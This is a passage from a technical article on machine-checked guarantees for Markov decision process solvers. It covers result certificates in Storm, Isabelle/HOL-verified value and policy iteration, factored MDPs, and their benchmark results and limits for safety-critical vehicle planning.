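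When the objective is to minimise crashes, the certificate also guarantees that the policy taking the minimising action in each state crashes with probability at most x, however the solver found x. To show that this policy is close to optimal, the solver must also provide a lower bound on the minimum crash probability.

Lower bounds are harder because of the loops. In the four-state example, a solver might falsely claim that the chance of reaching q2 from q0 and q1 is at least 1. An update leaves both values at 1, so that test alone would accept the claim. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require a rank for each state, a whole number or infinity that shows the system's progress towards the target.

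| Claim | Output for each state | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum or maximum probability is at most x | x | An update raises no value |
| The maximum probability is at least x | x and a rank | An update lowers no value; every state with x above 0 has a finite rank; outside the target, some action that doesn't lower x can lead to a state of lower rank |
| The minimum probability is at least x | x and a rank | The same, except that every action must be able to lead to a state of lower rank |

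For the false claim of 1, the only action in q1 that doesn't lower the value is a4. It leads to q0 or q1, and q0 leads only to q1. The checker rejects the claim because q0 and q1 would each need a lower rank than the other, which is impossible. For the true value of 0.56, a3 doesn't lower the value and can lead directly to q2. The checker accepts the ranks 0 for q2, 1 for q1 and 2 for q0.

The certificates also cover expected rewards and costs. Suppose each step costs 1 and the system reaches its goal with probability 1/2 per step. The expected cost x satisfies x = 1 + x/2, so it is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation. To certify an infinite cost, the solver must therefore show that the system has a nonzero probability of never reaching its goal. Under the usual convention, a robot with any chance of crashing on the way has an infinite expected travel time.

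### What the certificates cost

The checker works with exact fractions, so an error in the sixteenth digit can make it reject a certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues tested several ways of producing certificates in Storm on 447 benchmark problems, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. They included models with loops that the standard collection lacks.

| Method in Storm | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result within the limits |
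|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration with exact fractions | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding and 5% smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Smoothing makes each new value a weighted average of the old value and the update, here 5% and 95%. This keeps the bounds moving in one direction, which makes them less sensitive to rounding but slows convergence.

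Most of the 225 invalid certificates are probably due to rounding, and Storm's bounds may still be correct to many digits. But the invalid certificates show that ordinary floating-point results rarely come with a proof unless the solver is designed with special care. Together, the exact method and the last method in the table certified 396 of the 447 problems.

For policy iteration, producing a certificate took at most about twice as long as an ordinary run, and for interval iteration it typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Adding the verified checker roughly doubled the total time. The checker finished within a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states and usually within 30 seconds on models with up to a million. It spent much of that time reading the certificate from a text file, which would be faster with a more compact format.

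Producing the certificate usually exceeded the time limit for models with more than 10 million states. The 2011 ACAS X table, with 8.7 million states, is just below that size, and the smallest sidewalk game, with 16 million, is above it. The certificates also don't yet cover stochastic games, so they can't be used for the sidewalk games regardless of size.

A valid certificate applies only to the MDP that the checker receives. Unverified code in Storm builds that MDP from a description in a modelling language. If that code drops a transition that leads to a crash, the certificate can be valid for a model in which the crash never happens. Checking does catch errors in the solver, and it helped Chatterjee and colleagues find and fix bugs in Storm while they were writing the new code.

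## MDP solvers with machine-checked proofs

While a certificate shows that one answer is correct, a verified solver comes with a theorem that all its answers are correct, as long as the input meets the theorem's assumptions. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz published such theorems in 2023 for several standard algorithms, and in 2025 for an algorithm that handles MDPs too large to write out as a table.

### From a definition to a program

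The Isabelle/HOL formalization defines an MDP as states, actions, transition probabilities and a bounded reward, with at least one available action in every state. To use the theorems for a particular MDP, someone first has to show that it fits this definition.

The word "optimal" also needs a definition. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz construct the probability distribution over all the endless runs that a policy can produce, and define the policy's value as the expected discounted reward of a run. Earlier projects defined value as the sum over all steps of the expected reward at each step. The sum is easier to handle in proofs but further from what people mean by value, and if a definition is wrong, every theorem that relies on it will be about the wrong quantity. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore started from the runs and proved that the two definitions agree.

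They then wrote each algorithm as a mathematical function and proved that its result is optimal or ε-optimal for every finite MDP. Such a function can't run on a computer, because it works with abstract sets and real numbers. They replaced these objects in stages, a method known as stepwise refinement. For example, a set of actions became a search tree, and a real number became an exact fraction. They proved that each replacement leaves the result unchanged. Isabelle then translated the final version into the programming language Standard ML. The definitions and proofs total about 13,000 lines.

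### Why the stopping rule works

Value iteration stops when every state's value changes by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in a round, and this stopping rule has a short proof. Let v and v′ be the values before and after the last round. Let ‖u − w‖ be the largest absolute difference between u and w in any state, and let δ = ‖v′ − v‖.

One Bellman update multiplies the distance between two value functions by at most γ. The optimal values V* don't change under an update, and v′ is the update of v, so

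‖V* − v′‖ ≤ γ‖V* − v‖ ≤ γ(‖V* − v′‖ + δ)

which gives ‖V* − v′‖ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

The program returns the policy π that takes the best action in each state according to v′. Updating v′ once more, with π's actions, changes it by at most γδ. The true values of π, written V_π, don't change under an update with π's own actions, so

‖V_π − v′‖ ≤ γ‖V_π − v′‖ + γδ

and this distance is also at most γδ/(1 − γ). Together, the two distances mean that π falls short of the optimum by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). This is less than ε whenever δ is below ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

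For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.0013. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the first guess is 0, value iteration stops within about 130 rounds.

### Other ways to reach the same values

Policy iteration starts from any policy and solves a system of linear equations for its exact values. It then switches each state to the best action under those values, and repeats until no action changes. The result is exactly optimal, but solving the equations takes about a thousand times as much arithmetic for ten times as many states. Modified policy iteration replaces the exact solution with a few quick updates that use the current policy's actions. Its proof requires starting values low enough that an update doesn't lower the value of any state.

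Gauss-Seidel value iteration overwrites each state's value as soon as it computes a new one, so later states in the same round can use it. Suppose state 0 earns 1 at every step and stays in place, state 1 leads to state 0, and state 2 leads to state 1. With γ = 0.95 and initial values of 0, the two methods compare as follows.

| Values | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration, round 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
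| Gauss-Seidel, round 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary value iteration, round 3 | 2.85 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| Gauss-Seidel, round 3 | 2.85 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| True values | 20 | 19 | 18.05 |

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also verified backward induction, which works backward from a fixed final step. The designers of ACAS X used this method for their table. Backward induction needs no discount, so it can compute the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. The theorems for the other algorithms require a discount factor below 1.

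### Missing steps in a textbook

The formal proofs follow Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), a standard textbook. Its treatment of the Gauss-Seidel method turned out to have two gaps.

A Bellman update chooses the best action in every state. In ordinary value iteration, the choice in one state doesn't affect the new value of another, so a single policy can be best in every state. In the Gauss-Seidel method, the new value of a state also depends on the choices in the states before it. Puterman assumed that a single policy could still be best in every state, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved it by going through the states in order. If a policy is already best for all the earlier states, it stays best for them when the best action for the next state is added, because that action doesn't affect their new values.

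The textbook also gave no proof that the policy returned at the end is ε-optimal. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved this, but they had to change the algorithm's last step so that it picks the actions during a Gauss-Seidel round instead of an ordinary one. The original step probably returns an ε-optimal policy too, because an ordinary update after the last round changes no value by more than γδ, which is enough for the stopping rule's argument to hold.

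### Fast arithmetic first, exact arithmetic last

Exact fractions make the guarantee possible, but they are also the main drawback. If all probabilities are in hundredths and γ is 19/20, each round can multiply a denominator by 2,000. After 130 rounds, the denominator can have about 430 digits. The problem is worse for the Gauss-Seidel method because its fractions also grow from state to state within a round.

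Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tested the solvers on 47 problems from ten families of planning puzzles in the 2018 International Planning Competition. They set γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, with limits of four hours per problem and 4 GB of memory. None of the problems models a real vehicle, although some have names such as crossing-traffic and triangle-tireworld. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

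| Solver | Value iteration | Gauss-Seidel | Policy iteration | Modified policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, floating-point | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Verified algorithm, floating-point | 41 | 41 | 22 | 42 |
| Verified algorithm, exact fractions | 24 | 19 | 14 | 27 |
| Fast unverified solver, then the verified exact one | 40 | 37 | – | – |

Storm, which also used exact arithmetic, finished 29 problems. The verified code is not inherently slow. With floating-point numbers, it finished more problems than PRISM under three of the four algorithms. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz suspect this is partly because PRISM's designers optimised it for compressed models. However, the floating-point version has no correctness guarantee.

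The method in the last row recovers the guarantee with little extra computation. The proof of the stopping rule holds for any v, however it was computed. An unverified program, written in Rust for speed, can therefore run all the rounds in floating-point arithmetic and pass its final values to the verified solver, which does one exact round and checks the change. If the change is below the threshold, the policy is ε-optimal even if the Rust program has bugs. Otherwise, the verified solver runs more rounds until the change is below the threshold.

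This also means that the method can guarantee a smaller ε than the 0.05 chosen. At γ = 0.95, ε = 0.000001 requires a change below about 0.000000026, which is still far larger than the rounding error in a 16-digit number. A developer could set ε to the accuracy a vehicle needs, but the guarantee would still apply only to discounted rewards.

### Twenty computers in a ring

According to Schäffeler's dissertation, the exact solvers handle MDPs with up to hundreds of thousands of states. Many systems have far more, because the number of states multiplies with every new component. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), Guestrin, Koller and colleagues use the fact that most components affect only a few others. Their example is a network administrator maintaining a group of computers.

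In Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's version, the computers form a ring, and each is either working or broken. If the administrator does nothing, a computer's chance of working at the next step depends only on its own state and that of the previous computer in the ring.

| This computer | Previous computer | Chance of working at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.9 |
| Working | Broken | 0.7 |
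| Broken | Working | 0.2 |
| Broken | Broken | 0.1 |

At each step the administrator can restart one computer, which is then certain to work at the next step. The reward is 1 for every working computer. Twenty computers have 1,048,576 joint states, but twenty copies of this small table describe all of them. An MDP in this compressed form is called a factored MDP.

The value function doesn't compress in the same way, so the algorithm approximates it with a weighted sum of simple basis functions. In this example, one basis function is always 1, and each computer has its own, which is 1 if that computer works and 0 if not. The estimated value of a state is a fixed amount w₀ plus a weight for each working computer. For twenty computers, the algorithm needs 21 weights instead of about a million values.

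Approximate policy iteration then repeats three steps. It finds the weights that best fit the current policy, picks the best actions under the new estimate, and measures the Bellman error, the largest change one Bellman update would make to the estimate. It stops when the weights no longer change, the error is small enough, or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

A ring of three computers with γ = 0.9 is small enough to work through by hand. The first policy is to do nothing, and its best weights are 8.04 for w₀ and 3.57 for each computer. The gain from a restart is 0.9 · 3.57 times the chance that the computer would otherwise be broken at the next step.

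| Computer to restart | Gain |
|---|---|
| Broken, previous one broken | 2.89 |
| Broken, previous one working | 2.57 |
| Working, previous one broken | 0.96 |
| Working, previous one working | 0.32 |

The new policy follows this list in order, so the administrator restarts a computer that matches the highest possible row. The best weights for this policy are 23.65 and 1.92. They leave the order of the list unchanged, so the algorithm stops with a Bellman error of 0.29.

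### Fewer constraints for the same answer

A linear programme finds the weights that minimise an error φ. For every state, φ must be at least the absolute difference between the estimate and its update under the current policy. This takes two constraints per state, which makes 16 for three computers and about two million for twenty.

Variable elimination reduces the number of constraints. Suppose a program has to find the largest value of f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + h(x₃, x₄), where each x is 0 or 1. It can find the best x₁ for each value of x₂ instead of trying all 16 combinations. This replaces f with a function of x₂ alone. The program then eliminates x₂ in the same way, and so on. Each step checks at most four combinations, however long the chain is. Guestrin and colleagues apply this idea to the constraints and get a smaller linear programme with the same best weights.

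Formalising the algorithm led Schäffeler and Abdulaziz to change it in three places:

- The rule for listing the computers that matter to an action left out those that affect the outcome of doing nothing. The gain from a restart depends on them, so they added them and assume that the omission was an oversight.
- The original method could produce constraints that set a variable to minus infinity, which their linear-programme solvers don't accept. They proved that leaving these out doesn't change the possible weights.
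- Different parts of the policy create their own auxiliary variables, and two variables with the same name would interfere with each other. They gave each one a distinct tag.

An experienced programmer might have dealt with all three without comment. In Isabelle, the proof doesn't go through until somebody does.

### Checking a linear programme's answer

The verified program passes the linear programme to SoPlex, an unverified solver that can calculate with exact fractions, then checks SoPlex's answer.

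For example, suppose the task is to minimise 2x + 3y, subject to x + y ≥ 4 and x + 3y ≥ 6. The solver returns x = 3 and y = 1, with a total of 9, along with the multipliers 1.5 and 0.5. The checker first confirms that the answer meets both constraints. It then multiplies the first constraint by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 and adds them up:

1.5(x + y) + 0.5(x + 3y) = 2x + 3y ≥ 1.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 6 = 9

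So no permitted x and y can give less than 9. Such multipliers exist for every linear programme that has an optimal solution, and checking them takes much less work than finding them. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved the checker correct, so a faulty solver can cause the program to fail but can't make it accept wrong weights. Other verified programs could also use the checker, because it isn't specific to MDPs.

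### What the error bound covers

Approximate policy iteration doesn't let the user choose ε in advance. Once the weights have stopped changing, the Bellman error gives a bound:

(1 − γ) · distance ≤ 2γ · error

For γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.01, the distance is at most 0.38.

The 2025 paper and the Isabelle proof define "distance" differently. As printed in the paper, the theorem bounds the gap between the optimal values and the program's estimate of them. This bound can fail when γ is 0, because the right-hand side is then 0, but the estimate is exact only if the basis functions can reproduce the rewards exactly. The Isabelle statement in the 2024 preprint instead bounds an error of the returned policy, and Schäffeler's dissertation also describes the theorem as a bound on how far that policy is from optimal. The formula is correct for this quantity. The estimate is within error/(1 − γ)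 of both the optimal values and the policy's own values, so the policy's values are within 2 · error/(1 − γ) of optimal, or 0.40 in the example. A more careful argument adds a factor of γ, which lowers the bound to 0.38.

The misprint does not affect the software, because Isabelle checked the formal statement and not the typeset one. For the same reason, readers who rely on a machine-checked theorem have to look at the formal statement.

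A gap of 0.38 is far too large to certify a safety-critical policy. If a crash has a penalty of 1 and nothing else affects the reward, the bound allows up to 38 more crashes per 100 trips than the best policy, even before accounting for the discount. Guaranteeing a gap of one in a million would require a Bellman error below 0.000000026. Running the algorithm longer won't reduce the error that far, because the weights are already the best for the chosen basis functions. That requires adding better basis functions, but with enough of them to represent any value function, the method loses its advantage over a table.

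The bound can also be very pessimistic. In the ring of three, the bound on the loss is 18 · 0.29, or about 5.2, while the true values lie between 22 and 28. The policy that the algorithm finds is optimal, so its actual loss is 0. A developer could use the algorithm to find a good policy and then compute its crash probability separately, as Chakraborty and colleagues do with their controllers. With current certificate checkers, though, this works only if the model is small enough to write out in full, and factored MDPs are meant for models that are too large for that.

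### How far the verified program scales

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz ran the program on a laptop processor with γ = 0.9. Besides rings, they tested star-shaped networks, which are simpler. The weights settled within five rounds in every run.

| Computers | States | Constraints without elimination (ring) | Constraints with elimination (ring) | Time, ring | Time, star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 4,378 | 1.9 s | 0.7 s |
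| 11 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 25,258 | 12 s | 1.5 s |
| 15 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 48,778 | 35 s | 2.3 s |
| 19 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 79,978 | 92 s | 3.7 s |

For the ring, elimination helps only from about 15 computers, but its advantage then grows quickly. SoPlex couldn't find an exact solution for larger rings. The largest star had 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, and took 45 seconds to solve. Guestrin and colleagues reported results for more than 10⁴⁰ states with their own unverified program.

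These results cover only speed and size. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz don't report the Bellman errors of the runs, so it is unclear how strong a guarantee any of the policies had. At γ = 0.9, the guaranteed bound is 18 times the Bellman error.

The method suits networks because each computer depends on only one or two others. It would suit the sidewalk model of Junges and colleagues less well, because each of the pedestrian's steps depends on which obstacle, waypoint and piece of litter is nearest, and so can depend on every object on the grid.

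### Other machine-checked work on MDPs

Before Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's work, Vajjha and colleagues published CertRL in 2021, a library for the theorem prover Coq with proofs that value iteration and policy iteration for MDPs are correct. They compared the resulting policy only with policies that always take the same action in the same state. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also proved that no policy does better by choosing actions at random or by taking the past into account.

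Also in 2021, Chevallier and Fleuriot proved in Isabelle that value iteration and policy iteration solve finite MDPs. They had already noticed that Puterman's book doesn't prove that the Bellman update is well defined. Neither project produced an efficient program. Both sets of proofs are about the mathematics, so a programmer who implements the algorithm by hand can still make mistakes.

*Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (November 2026) added an Isabelle formalisation for models that have rewards but no choice of actions. Schäffeler's dissertation leaves POMDPs, continuous MDPs and stochastic games to future work. No verified POMDP solver seems to have appeared by December 2026, though one in a different theorem prover could easily have escaped notice. This gap is important for vehicles because the T-junction planner of Bouton and colleagues has to solve a POMDP, and so does ACAS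 X when its sensors are noisy.

### What the proofs take for granted

Users of a verified solver still have to trust Isabelle's small proof checker, the translation of the verified functions into Standard ML or Scala, the compiler for that language, and the computer that runs the solver. Millions of other programs also depend on the compiler and the hardware, so faults there are more likely to be found than faults in the code that reads the problem, which has had much less use.

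If a parser dropped the minus sign from a crash penalty, the verified solver would return a policy that seeks out crashes, along with a valid guarantee that it is ε-optimal. Testing would quickly catch such an error, but it might miss a wrong probability in one of a million transitions. Schäffeler's dissertation proposes verified parsers and formal definitions of the languages used to write MDPs. These would ensure that the solver works on the model its author wrote, but not that the model or the reward is right.

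Neither paper solves an MDP for a vehicle. The 2011 version of the ACAS X table would be a natural test for verified backward induction, because its calculation has a fixed number of rounds and no discount. But it has 8.7 million states, which makes it many times larger than the problems the exact solvers have handled.
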